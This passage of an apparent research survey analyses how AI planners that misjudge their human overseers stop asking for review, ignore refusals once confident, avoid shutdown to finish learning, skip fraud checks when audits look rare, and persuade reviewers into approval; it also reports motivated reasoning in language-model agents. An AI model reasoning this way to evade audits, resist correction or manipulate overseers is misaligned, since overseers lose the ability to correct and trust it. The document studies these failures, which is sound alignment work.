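Overrating the reviewer is easier to correct. A planner that assigns a 50% probability to the reviewer being careful will ask. If the reviewer is confused, the first verdict is wrong 70% of the time, and a single wrong verdict makes the planner stop asking.

The same process can mislead a planner that starts with a reasonable belief. Suppose it starts at 50% and the reviewer is careful. One wrong verdict among the first two is enough to make the planner stop asking, and nothing it sees afterwards can make it start again. Including cases where later wrong verdicts make it stop, a short-sighted planner stops asking a careful reviewer about 22% of the time. It could avoid this if the company showed it audited verdicts on other people's batches.

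### When a patient planner pays to find out

A planner that looks further ahead may ask even when sending is better for the current batch. At a 40% chance of a careful reviewer, asking about the first batch is worth 1.56 on average, 0.44 less than sending it. If the verdict proves right, which has probability 0.54, asking about the next batch is worth 3.8. If it proves wrong, the planner goes back to sending, which is worth 2. With two batches left, asking about the first is therefore worth 1.56 + 0.54 × 3.8 + 0.46 × 2 = 4.53, while sending both is worth 4.

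If the planner gives the careful reviewer a 20% chance, the first request lowers the planner's expected value by 2.12. After one right verdict, asking is still worth only 1.8, so the planner needs a second right verdict before asking becomes the better choice. Working backwards from the last batch shows that the test is worthwhile only if at least six batches are left. A planner that gives the careful reviewer no chance will never run the test. If a refusal shuts the planner down for good, testing also risks everything it could have earned later.

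Patience therefore makes wrong beliefs less likely to last, but they still can. Even a planner that explores optimally may get a run of bad verdicts from a good reviewer and sensibly stop exploring.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines the general form of this problem. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, which are correct about everything that happens when everyone plays these strategies but may be false about situations that never come up. The payment planner that always sends its batches fits the definition. It expects an average of 2 and gets 2, and its mistake is about verdicts that nobody ever gives.

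*Self Confirming Equilibrium and Lucas Critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) contrasts self-confirming equilibrium with the case of a government that adopts a bad new policy because of a false belief. The policy's results provide evidence against the belief. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the players' mistake leads to an action that produces no such evidence, so they leave the equilibrium only if they experiment enough with other actions.

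*Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) gives conditions under which learners do experiment enough. In its model, players meet at random, see only what happens in their own matches and update by Bayes' rule. If the players live long and are very patient, their long-run behaviour approximates a Nash equilibrium.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Self-confirming equilibrium requires beliefs to match whatever the player sees, but a misspecified model may be unable to match it. Esponda and Pouzo replace the exact match with the best available fit. Let σ be a player's strategy, with σ(*x* | *s*) the probability of action *x* after signal *s*. Let *Q* be the true distribution of consequences, *Q*<sub>θ</sub> the distribution under parameter θ, and *D* the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The misfit of θ is

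$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_{s,x} p(s)\,\sigma(x\mid s)\; D\big(Q(\cdot\mid s,x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid s,x)\big)$$

A strategy profile is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if each player has a belief that meets two conditions:

- Every action the player uses has the highest expected payoff under that belief.
- The belief gives positive probability only to values of θ that minimise *K*(σ, θ).

Because σ appears in the formula, the player's behaviour determines which errors count towards *K*. An action the player never takes adds nothing to *K*, however badly the model predicts its consequences. If the model can match the true distribution, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is also a self-confirming equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players learn by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

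One of their examples is an instructor who sees a student perform, offers praise or criticism, and sees the student perform again. The two performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the feedback has no effect. The instructor wants a good second performance but dislikes giving dishonest feedback. Suppose that criticising an above-average performance or praising a below-average one lowers her utility by twice the performance's distance from the average. If she knew that feedback has no effect, she would praise above-average performances and criticise below-average ones.

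Her model leaves out regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. She assumes the second performance equals the first plus random noise and some effect of her feedback. Suppose she starts out giving honest feedback. The students she criticises average −0.80 at first and then 0, so they seem to improve by 0.80. The students she praises seem to get worse by 0.80. She concludes that criticism improves performance by 1.60 relative to praise, and starts to criticise moderately good performances too.

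This changes which students are in each group, and so her estimates. The grouping and the estimates are consistent when she criticises every performance below +0.88, about 81% of them. Criticised students then improve by 0.33 on average and praised students fall by 1.43. More classes would make her surer of these figures. If she gave praise and criticism at random, she would see an average change of zero in both groups.

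However, trying every action does not always correct a wrong model. In another example, a monopolist sells an average of 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10. The true demand line is 42 − 4 × price, but the monopolist considers only lines with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope between 3 and 3.5. After charging 10 for a long time, the monopolist fits a line that makes a price of 2 look better. After charging 2 for a long time, the best fit is 40 − 3 × price, which predicts revenue of 100 at a price of 10, when the true figure is 20. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 of every 36 periods and 10 in the other. The monopolist keeps charging both prices and never learns the demand at either. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, note that the actions of such learners sometimes never converge.

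### A prior that rules out the test

The ideal agent AIXI gives positive probability to every computable environment, including the true one if it is computable. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI can still hold a false belief forever. Under the paper's *dogmatic prior*, the agent expects ruin if it ever departs from a fixed policy, which can be any computable policy, such as never asking the reviewer.

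Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be a small number. The construction has three steps:

1. Start with an ordinary AIXI prior, which averages over all computable environments.
2. Add an environment that behaves exactly like that average for as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives reward 0 forever after the first departure.
3. Give the added environment a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the original average the remaining ε/(1 + ε).

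While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule never changes their weights. Departing from the policy can earn reward only if the added environment is false, so the expected value of departing is at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε = 0.1, the agent is 91% sure that asking means ruin, and it will never ask as long as it expects more than 0.1 from not asking.

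Leike and Hutter contrast this with pure prediction, where changing the universal prior changes the number of errors on a computable sequence by at most a constant. An agent's prior, however, can prevent it from ever seeing the relevant data. They designed the dogmatic prior to be harmful, so their result proves that AIXI has no general guarantee, but not that a reasonable prior would also be harmful. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to other classes of environments.

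Extra exploration can weaken the trap. Meulemans and colleagues mention *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. A payment planner that assigns a 40% probability to the reviewer being careful would ask about 40% of the time and soon find out whether the reviewer is careful. But exploration is not always safe around overseers, because a planner that has always asked could use the same method to find out what happens when it bypasses the reviewer.

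### Fully updated deference

Successful learning can also end an AI's deference to its overseers. This argument, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*, comes from MIRI, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. It challenges the proposal that an AI will accept correction because it is uncertain what people want.

Suppose a planner thinks people have one of three goals, each equally likely. If it pursues the right goal it achieves 10, and if it pursues a wrong one it achieves 0. People know their goal and would achieve 7 without the planner. Its options are worth the following:

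| Planner's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| pick a goal and act now | 3.3 |
| shut down and leave it to people | 7 |
| watch people until the goal is clear, then act | close to 10 |

Uncertainty about people's goal makes shutting down better than acting at once, but learning the goal first is better still. A planner that foresees this has a reason to avoid being shut down before it has finished learning. Designers can't easily prevent the learning by making people's behaviour uninformative. Shutting down is worth 7 only because what people do depends on their goal, and that same dependence lets the planner learn the goal by watching them. If no observation could resolve some of the uncertainty, the planner averages over that part and behaves as if it had a fixed goal.

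Once the planner has learned all it expects to learn, objections have little effect. Suppose the payment planner is 99.9% sure that a batch is sound, and the reviewer, who is right 90% of the time, refuses it. The planner's confidence falls to 99.1%, and sending the batch is still worth 9.6. Dropping the batch would become the better choice only after three independent refusals, and if the planner were completely certain, no number of refusals would change its decision.

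The reply is again that this does harm only if the model is wrong. If the true goal is among the three, the planner achieves 10 where people would have achieved 7. But if the true goal is a fourth one, Berk's theorem implies that the planner can become just as certain of whichever of the three fits best. Suppose pursuing that goal is worth 4 by people's real standard. The planner still expects 10, so it continues, although shutting down would be worth 7.

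*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about which colour that is. It would have a reason to ask people about the colour, but no answer could persuade it that they don't want paperclips.

### Noticing that no setting fits

A planner could protect itself by checking whether any of its candidates explains what people do. The burn-in test for missing features does this once, before the robot starts to act on its own estimates, while *confidence-aware* methods do it continuously. Fisac and colleagues (2018) developed the idea for robots that predict where pedestrians will walk. When people move in ways that are unlikely under the robot's model, the robot becomes less confident in its predictions.

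*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied it to learning what people want. The robot uses the noisily rational model and keeps a joint belief about the noise level β and the weights θ that the human puts on the features of the task. If some θ makes the human's behaviour look deliberate, the robot settles on that θ with a small β. If none does, the robot's belief shifts to large β for every θ. At very large β, every θ predicts the same random behaviour, so the robot keeps its prior over θ.

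In the first experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

- **Known feature.** When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right feature with high confidence.
- **Missing feature.** When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had low confidence in every explanation, as it should.
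- **Correlated feature.** With a different starting position, some routes that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. From one of these, the robot confidently concluded that the person cared about the laptop.
- **Awkward feature.** When people kept the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, although the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. One demonstration was not enough to identify the feature, but all 12 together were.

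Bobu and colleagues then studied people who pushed the arm to correct it while it was moving. The robot compared each push with the gentlest push that would have changed the features it knew about by the same amount. A much harder push suggested that the person was trying to change something else. In a user study with 12 people, some tasks involved tilting the cup upright when the robot's model had no feature for the cup's angle. A robot with a fixed noise level treated these pushes as evidence about the features it did know. The robot that used the comparison to estimate its confidence had significantly lower regret when a correction concerned a missing feature, and the two methods performed about equally well when the robot knew the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but saw no significant difference in how well the robot completed the task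 or understood what they wanted. The method can reduce mistaken learning from such corrections, but it cannot add the missing feature to the robot's model.

The correlated-feature case matters most for overseers. If the planner knows that the careless payment reviewer values a faulty batch at −30, no value of β fits her 90% approval rate for faulty batches, so the planner can tell that something is wrong. If it also has to infer how she values faulty batches, it can fit her approvals perfectly by wrongly concluding that she likes them, and it stays confident. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a misspecification is more likely to go undetected in this way when the model is more expressive. This qualifies the advice from Milli and colleagues to err towards complex models.

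The planner's response to low confidence also matters. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot might stop and ask for clarification, or might dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on. Carrying on is dangerous if the correction is an order to stop. A planner that attributes everything it can't explain to human noise will also defer less. The payment planner consults a noisily rational reviewer only if β is below about 64, according to the boundary that Agrawal and colleagues derived. If puzzling verdicts push its estimate of β above that level, it will stop asking, even if the verdicts are puzzling only because its model is too simple.

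### Language-model agents and their priors

These results assume that the planner at least applies Bayes' rule to all its evidence. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested how four language-model agents handle evidence that conflicts with their prior beliefs. Yang first measured which claims each agent found plausible. In 1,800 runs, the agents then analysed artificial data on medicine, elections and military forecasts, in which the labels changed but the numbers stayed the same. These were data-analysis tasks, but a planner that judges its reviewer from an audit log has similar freedom to decide what counts as evidence.

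In the main medical task, an exposure raised the risk of throat cancer. The correct analysis adjusted for patients' characteristics before the exposure. Adjusting for later doctor visits and medication hid part of the effect. GLM-5.2 concluded in every run that the exposure caused cancer when it was called alcohol, but in 12% of runs when it was called a COVID-19 vaccine. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the flawed adjustment in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccine runs.

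A Bayesian with different beliefs about alcohol and vaccines could also reach different conclusions from the same data. To look for an effect beyond prior beliefs, Yang built a second version in which the exposure was harmless and the flawed adjustment made it look harmful. GLM-5.2 now preferred that adjustment in 20% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccine runs. Its choice of method seemed to depend on the result the method gave, and Yang treats this as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning.

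GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception. It never preferred the flawed adjustment in either version, and its yes-or-no conclusions stayed largely the same across labels in medicine and military forecasting, though not in elections. The gap between GLM-5.2's alcohol and vaccine conclusions also shrank, from 88 percentage points to 54, when Yang's instructions specified which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure.

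## How do overseers differ from a fixed probability distribution?

A planner that learns about a reviewer from past verdicts assumes that the next verdicts will come from the same source. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, state this assumption for supervised learning, where a program learns to predict outcomes from examples. All the examples *Z* are independent draws from one distribution 𝒟, and the program looks for the parameters θ with the smallest average loss ℓ:

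$$\theta_{SL} = \arg\min_\theta E_{Z\sim\mathcal D}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

The program's actions don't affect the fixed distribution 𝒟. A reviewer who is right about 90% of batches regardless of how the planner behaves fits this description, and her verdicts are still informative.

Several guarantees from earlier sections assume that the overseer behaves like a fixed probability distribution. Berk's theorem concerns repeated draws from one source. Good calibration on past verdicts is evidence about future ones only if both come from the same distribution. The simulation lemma assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This allows for an overseer who reacts to an action, for example by refusing a strange batch. If she reacts to the planner's overall policy, the lemma applies only if the state also records what her reaction depends on, such as how tired or suspicious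 she is.

### A reviewer who tires

Suppose the payment reviewer is right 90% of the time when the planner submits 10% of its batches and 60% of the time when it submits all of them, with accuracy falling in a straight line in between. The planner chooses at random which batches to submit and sends the others without asking, which is worth 2 each. If it submits a share *s*, the reviewer's accuracy is *r* = 0.933 − *s*/3, and the average batch is worth

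$$2 + s\,(14r - 8) \approx 2 + 5.07s - 4.67s^2$$

| Share submitted | Reviewer's accuracy | Value of asking | Average value per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 6.60 | 2.46 |
| 54% | 0.75 | 4.55 | 3.38 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 2.87 | 2.78 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

A planner that has seen an accuracy of 0.9 and treats it as fixed submits everything. It expects 6.6 per batch and gets 2.4, slightly less than when it submitted only a tenth.

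More data would correct the planner's estimate but not its policy. It would learn that *r* is now 0.6, which is still above the threshold of 4/7, so it would go on submitting everything and earn about 1 less per batch than if it submitted 54%. The planner compares asking with sending for one batch at a time, at the accuracy it currently observes. It ignores the small loss of accuracy that each extra request causes on all the others.

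### Stable policies and optimal ones

Perdomo and colleagues call predictions *performative* when they influence the outcomes they are about. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. To model this, they replace 𝒟 with 𝒟(θ), the distribution that results when people respond to a model with parameters θ. There are then two things a designer might want:

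- A *performatively stable* model has the smallest loss on the data that it brings about itself. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A *performatively optimal* model has the smallest loss of all models when each is judged on the data that it would bring about.

The payment planner that submits everything is stable. The one that submits 54% is optimal but not stable, because at an accuracy of 0.75 each individual batch looks worth submitting.

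In an example from prior work, with numbers filled in, the stable forecast differs from the one with the lowest average squared error. An event would have a 70% chance if nobody predicted it, and every percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to that chance. The stable forecast is 75%, because announcing 75% makes the chance 75%. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83%, which raises the chance to only about 77%. This forecast is miscalibrated, but it has a lower error because it pushes the event closer to certainty, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

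Perdomo and colleagues prove that regular retraining, which designers often hope will correct such effects, converges to a unique stable model under three conditions: the loss curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least γ, its slope changes at a rate of at most β, and a change in the model's parameters θ moves the distribution by at most ε times as much, with ε less than γ/β. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If any condition fails, retraining may never settle, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also warns.

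The payment planner doesn't meet these conditions, because its choice jumps from sending everything to submitting everything at *r* = 4/7. Suppose the accuracy at full submission were 0.5 instead of 0.6, and company rules required the planner to submit at least 10%. After submitting everything, the planner would find that *r* is 0.5 and cut back to 10%. It would then find an accuracy of 0.9 and submit everything again, repeating this cycle forever.

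If the planner made small adjustments to the share of cases it asks the reviewer about, that share would settle at about 84%. At that share, the reviewer's accuracy is 4/7, so asking is worth exactly 2 and the planner earns no more than it would without a reviewer. The planner would earn the most, about 3.1, by asking about 42% of cases.

Similar jumps occur in practice. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) mention schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, which makes actual graduation rates jump at the cutoff. When responses jump like this, a single stable model may not exist. Even when responses are smooth, finding a stable model can be computationally intractable if the responses are strong.

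The learner can avoid both problems by choosing at random among all the models it has used so far. If the learner has *no regret*, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, this mixture is approximately stable however people respond. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) adds that the mixture can be turned into one stable model when the original conditions hold.

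These results make stability easy to reach, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, note that stable solutions can be far from optimal. The same is true for planners. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory to agents whose policy changes both the rewards and what happens next. In their simplest example, an agent takes action *a* with probability θ and *b* otherwise. The rewards are 1/2 − εθ for *a* and 1/2 + εθ for *b*. Always taking *b* is stable and earns 1/2 per step, but taking *a* with probability 1/4 earns 1/2 + ε/8, because the reward for *b* is higher when the agent sometimes takes *a*.

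The convergence theorem for retraining requires a penalty that keeps the policy spread out over many actions, with a strength λ that grows with the environment's sensitivity. With two states, a discount factor of 0.9, a reward sensitivity of 0.01 and no effect on transitions, the theorem requires λ above about 6,800. If rewards are at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so a planner with that penalty would hardly pursue reward. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may well converge without it.

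*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first method that provably finds the optimal policy in polynomial time. The method tries slightly different policies, compares their rewards after the environment has responded, and adjusts the policy in the direction that increases reward. The payment planner could do this by submitting 90% of its batches for a while instead of all of them, and measuring the rise in the average from 2.4 to 2.78. The proof still requires the environment to respond smoothly, every state to be visited regularly, and the penalty to be strong enough to outweigh the response.

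### Why a checking rate is not like the weather

A tired reviewer reacts to the planner without thinking about it. Other overseers decide how closely to watch the planner by predicting what it is likely to do.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, compares deciding whether to go out without an umbrella, given the chance of rain, with deciding whether to speed, given the chance of meeting the police. The chance of rain doesn't depend on how many people go out, but the police patrol more when more people speed. Tsebelis uses the term *Robinson Crusoe fallacy* for the mistake of treating a rational opponent as part of nature, as Crusoe did before he found a footprint on his island.

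Suppose a planner is rewarded for speed and can skip a fraud check. Skipping gains it 1 if nobody audits the batch and loses it 9 if somebody does. An audit costs the company 1, and a skipped check costs it 5 unless an audit finds it. Unlike the usual payment planner and reviewer, these two have conflicting interests. The table gives the planner's payoff first:

| | Company audits | Company doesn't audit |
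|---|---|---|
| **Planner skips the check** | −9, −1 | 1, −5 |
| **Planner does the check** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is an *inspection game*. For any pair of fixed choices, one side would do better by switching, so the only equilibrium is for both to randomise. The company audits 10% of batches, which makes the planner indifferent between doing a check and skipping it, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. The planner skips 20% of checks, which makes the company indifferent between auditing a batch and not, because an audit costs 1 and the expected loss from an unaudited batch is 0.2 × 5 = 1.

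If the planner happened to record an audit rate of 8% and treated it as fixed, it would expect to gain 0.2 per batch by skipping every check. But the company would respond by auditing every batch, and the planner would lose 9 on each one.

When the penalty rises from 9 to 19, the planner still skips 20% of checks in the new equilibrium, and the company halves its audit rate to 5%. By the planner's expected-value calculation, the higher penalty makes skipping worse, so it should skip less often. But the rate of skipping depends on the company's payoffs, which haven't changed. Tsebelis argues that two sides who simply switch to whatever has been paying better will end up at the same equilibrium, so the result doesn't require perfect rationality. It does depend on the form of the game. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), *Crime and Punishment*, a published exchange about the result, Bianco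 objects that the game should be repeated instead of played once.

When audits are scarce, even an equilibrium audit rate changes over time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of inspections and an opponent who can count them. With one audit for five batches, and a penalty equal to the gain from an undetected violation, the probability of an audit is 1/6 on the first batch. It rises to 1/5, 1/4 and 1/3 on the next three batches if the audit is still unused, and drops to zero once the audit has been used. An average rate from past months wouldn't show the rise or the drop.

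An inspector can do better by publicly committing to a fixed rate. If the company in the table made this commitment and audited 11% of batches, skipping would be worth 0.89 − 0.99 = −0.10, and the planner would do every check. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls such a commitment *leadership*. In von Stengel's game, if the inspector commits to the same random schedule as before, the inspectee acts legally for as long as any inspections remain. A planner facing a credible commitment like this is right to model the inspector as a chance node with a fixed probability.

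The economist Robert Lucas made a similar point about government policy in 1976. Economists had been predicting the effects of new policies by estimating from past data how people's spending, hiring and wage demands responded to events. Lucas objected that people choose how to respond partly by anticipating policy, so a new policy can change their responses. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high. But if a government kept inflation high to reduce unemployment, workers and firms would come to expect it, and the benefit would disappear.

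The *Lucas critique* in economics suggests that a planner should model what its overseers want and know, and derive their behaviour from that, because their wants and knowledge are more likely to stay the same than their behaviour is. In the audit example, a planner could predict from the company's costs, but not from the audit rate alone, how the rate would respond if it skipped more checks. The planner could be wrong about the costs too.

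### The overseer's model of the planner

An overseer needs a model of the planner to anticipate it, and that model may also be wrong. In *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), a person has expectations about which states a robot should reach or avoid. She gives the robot a reward function that, according to her own model of the robot and its surroundings, will make it meet those expectations. Mechergui and Sreedharan call the reward function *misspecified* if some policy that is optimal in the robot's actual situation violates one of her expectations.

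In Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor is mistaken about which is which. Any reward function that she thinks will lead the robot to safety makes it press the unsafe switch, and any that would really lead to safety looks wrong to her. Because no reward function works in both her model and reality, the robot would have to work out which state she wanted to reach and what she believed about the switches, rather than search for the reward function she "really" meant. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose an algorithm that infers her possible expectations from the reward function and asks her questions about them.

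An approval can mislead a planner for the same reason. Suppose a good batch is worth 10 to the payment reviewer and a faulty one costs her 30, so sending a batch with a 50% chance of being faulty is worth −10. She wrongly believes that the planner can recall a faulty batch, which would reduce the cost to 2. She therefore values sending at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 and approves. A planner that assumes she knows recall is impossible would conclude that a faulty batch costs her at most 10, when the true cost is 30.

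People also adapt to what they think a robot is doing. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, notes that people who know a robot is learning from them act differently than they would alone, because they try to teach it. A planner that treats a demonstration as ordinary behaviour will misinterpret it.

### Planning to change the overseer

Correcting the planner's model to include these reactions gives the planner new options. Dragan describes a robot car that treats the human driver's behaviour as a best response to the car's own plan. The car predicts the driver's response to each possible plan, then chooses the plan with the best predicted outcome for itself. In a driving simulator, this car earned more reward than one that treated people as moving obstacles. It sometimes merged in front of drivers because it predicted they would slow down.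 At an intersection, it backed up a little to get the other driver to go first.

The same calculation applies to beliefs and wishes. Suppose the payment planner is 99% sure that a batch is sound. Sending it is worth 9.6, but submitting it to a reviewer with accuracy 0.9 is worth only 8.88, because she might refuse a sound batch. If the planner could present the batch in a way that guaranteed her approval, it would gain 0.72 by its own estimate, even though its only goal is good payments. If only 80% of such batches were in fact sound, persuading her would lower the true value from 6.6 to 2, because she would no longer catch the faulty ones.

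*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual decision process so that the person's reward function can change, and the AI's actions can affect how it changes. In this paper, a policy influences the person if her reward function develops differently than it would if the AI did nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every optimal policy influences the person.

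In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. An AI that adds up his ratings as he gives them will choose to convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after changing to the second. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without the change, influencing the person is optimal for any sufficiently long planning horizon.

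Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but leaves others. Clickbait earns a click now and costs the user's trust later, so it appeals most to a recommender that looks only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement counts:

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| the person at each moment | rewards making people easier to please |
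| the person at the end | ignores all earlier objections |
| the person at the start | can prevent legitimate changes of mind |
| the person as they would have become without the AI | gives up on helping them change for the better, and may still influence them |
| the person at each moment, with influence forbidden | often permits only inaction |
| the person now, with no regard for later steps | still allows influence such as clickbait |
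| one version that the designer considers correct | the designer has to choose it |
| every version the person could become, all of whom must find the AI no worse than inaction | often permits only inaction |

When language models are trained on human ratings, people usually rate an answer after reading it, so the answer can influence the rating. A model can then score well by flattering raters or hiding information from them.

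A planner that treats its overseers as fixed has no reason to plan to influence them, because in its model nothing it does can change them. This gives some protection, but the planner can still change people by accident, for example by wearing out a reviewer. Trial-and-error training can also reward influencing people, even if nobody has given the system an explicit model of how people change.

A stable policy ignores its own effect on people, while an optimal policy uses that effect. If reviewing tires the reviewer, an optimal policy sends her fewer batches, which helps everyone, but if the policy can change what she believes or wants, it may manipulate her. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the designer has to decide which effects the planner may exploit.

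### When a stop is permanent

If a planner can draw from a fixed distribution as often as it likes, good and bad luck average out and its estimates improve. An overseer can end this process by shutting the planner down for good. A shutdown therefore limits what the planner can learn, as well as affecting its future rewards, as in the earlier example of a refusal that ended its work.

Suppose an overseer is either lenient, with a 0.1% chance of shutting the planner down after each batch, or strict, with a 1% chance. After 200 batches, a lenient overseer would have shut down 18% of planners and a strict one 87%. Every planner still running has seen no shutdowns. If it started with even odds, it now assigns an 86% probability to its overseer being lenient, even if the overseer is strict.

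Bayes' rule still holds, because beliefs are calibrated on average over all planners, including those that were shut down. But the strongest evidence that an overseer is strict is a shutdown, and a planner that has been shut down can't use that evidence. Designers who run many planners can avoid this problem by pooling the records of planners that were shut down with the records of those still running.

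Permanent failure also makes it harder to tell whether a plan could be improved. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) describes a *survival chain*, in which an agent must get through a series of stages to earn any reward. At each stage one of two actions is safe, and the other leads to permanent failure with some probability. In one version, another player decides which action is safe.

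Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of ten stages. One action is safe and the other fails 10% of the time. The other player picks which action is safe, with equal probability, and keeps it the same throughout. An agent that picks at random at every stage survives with probability 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. Changing its choice at any single stage makes no difference on average. But if it takes the same action at all ten stages, half the time that action is safe and it survives for certain. The other half, it survives with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so its average chance of survival is about 67%.

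The random policy is therefore *locally* stable, since no change at one stage improves it, but not *globally* stable, since a different plan would do better. With only one stage, the two notions are equivalent. They differ in longer chains because survival probabilities multiply, so a plan that is right at all stages half the time does better than one that is right half the time at each stage independently.

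Mandal proves that simple learning rules reach local stability however the environment responds to the agent. No such guarantee is possible for global stability. If the probabilities of each action's outcomes stay within a narrow range whatever the policy, a learner can come close to global stability, but the remaining gap grows as the range widens. These learning rules also assume that the agent can start a fresh run after each failure, which a planner can't do if its overseer has shut it down permanently.

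### When a fixed distribution is good enough

Treating overseers as fixed is often a reasonable simplification, and the error it introduces depends mainly on how strongly they respond. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss meets certain conditions, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most 2*L*ε/γ. *L* measures how much the loss can change with the data, γ measures how strongly convex the loss is, and ε measures how strongly people respond to the model, so halving their response halves the bound.

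In the payment example, a weak response from the overseers doesn't change the best policy. If their accuracy fell only from 0.9 to 0.88 as the planner went from submitting 10% to submitting everything, the planner would expect 6.6 and get 6.32, but submitting everything would still be best. This holds as long as accuracy at full submission is above about 0.74.

Spreading the work over many overseers can weaken their response to the planner's actions. If the planner's batches are a small part of each reviewer's workload, submitting more of them will hardly tire anyone. But this doesn't work if the reviewers talk to each other or follow a common policy, because one bad experience may then change how all of them behave. It also fails if many copies of the same planner share the reviewers, because the copies may overwhelm the reviewers together even though each correctly concludes that its own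 requests make no difference.

A slow response gives the planner time to update its estimates. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, study environments that adjust gradually to a new policy. If the payment reviewer took a year to decline from 0.9 to 0.6, a planner that re-estimated her accuracy every month would be off by at most about 0.025, or 0.35 in the value of asking. That is accurate enough for the next batch. But over the year the planner would still wear her out and end up earning 2.4, because it could not learn from its monthly estimates that its own requests caused the decline.

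A planner that wrongly treats its overseers as fixed loses only a little if every mistake is small and reversible, and it can then try something else. A fixed model is much riskier when one misjudged reaction could lead to a payment that nobody can reverse or a permanent shutdown.

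## Can planning for the worst case protect against a wrong model?

A planner that suspects its model of its human overseers is wrong can list the models it considers possible. Instead of averaging over them, it can find each action's worst result under any of them and choose the action whose worst result is best. This is the *maximin* rule, and the list is the *ambiguity set*. The planner doesn't weight the models in the set, so it can't give the true one too little weight, but someone still has to decide which models to include.

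### Choosing without a single probability

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gave the rule its standard justification. The paper starts from a puzzle due to Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls. A second holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. People tend to be indifferent between the two colours in each urn, but prefer any bet on the first urn to any bet on the second. No probabilities fit these choices, because black and red in the second urn would each need a probability below 1/2, and the two have to add up to 1.

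A set of probabilities does fit. If the share of black balls in the second urn could be anything from 30% to 70%, either bet on that urn is worth $30 in the worst case, against $50 for the first urn. In general, for a set *C* of probability distributions, the person chooses the option *f* with the highest value of

$$\min_{P \in C} E_P[u(f)]$$

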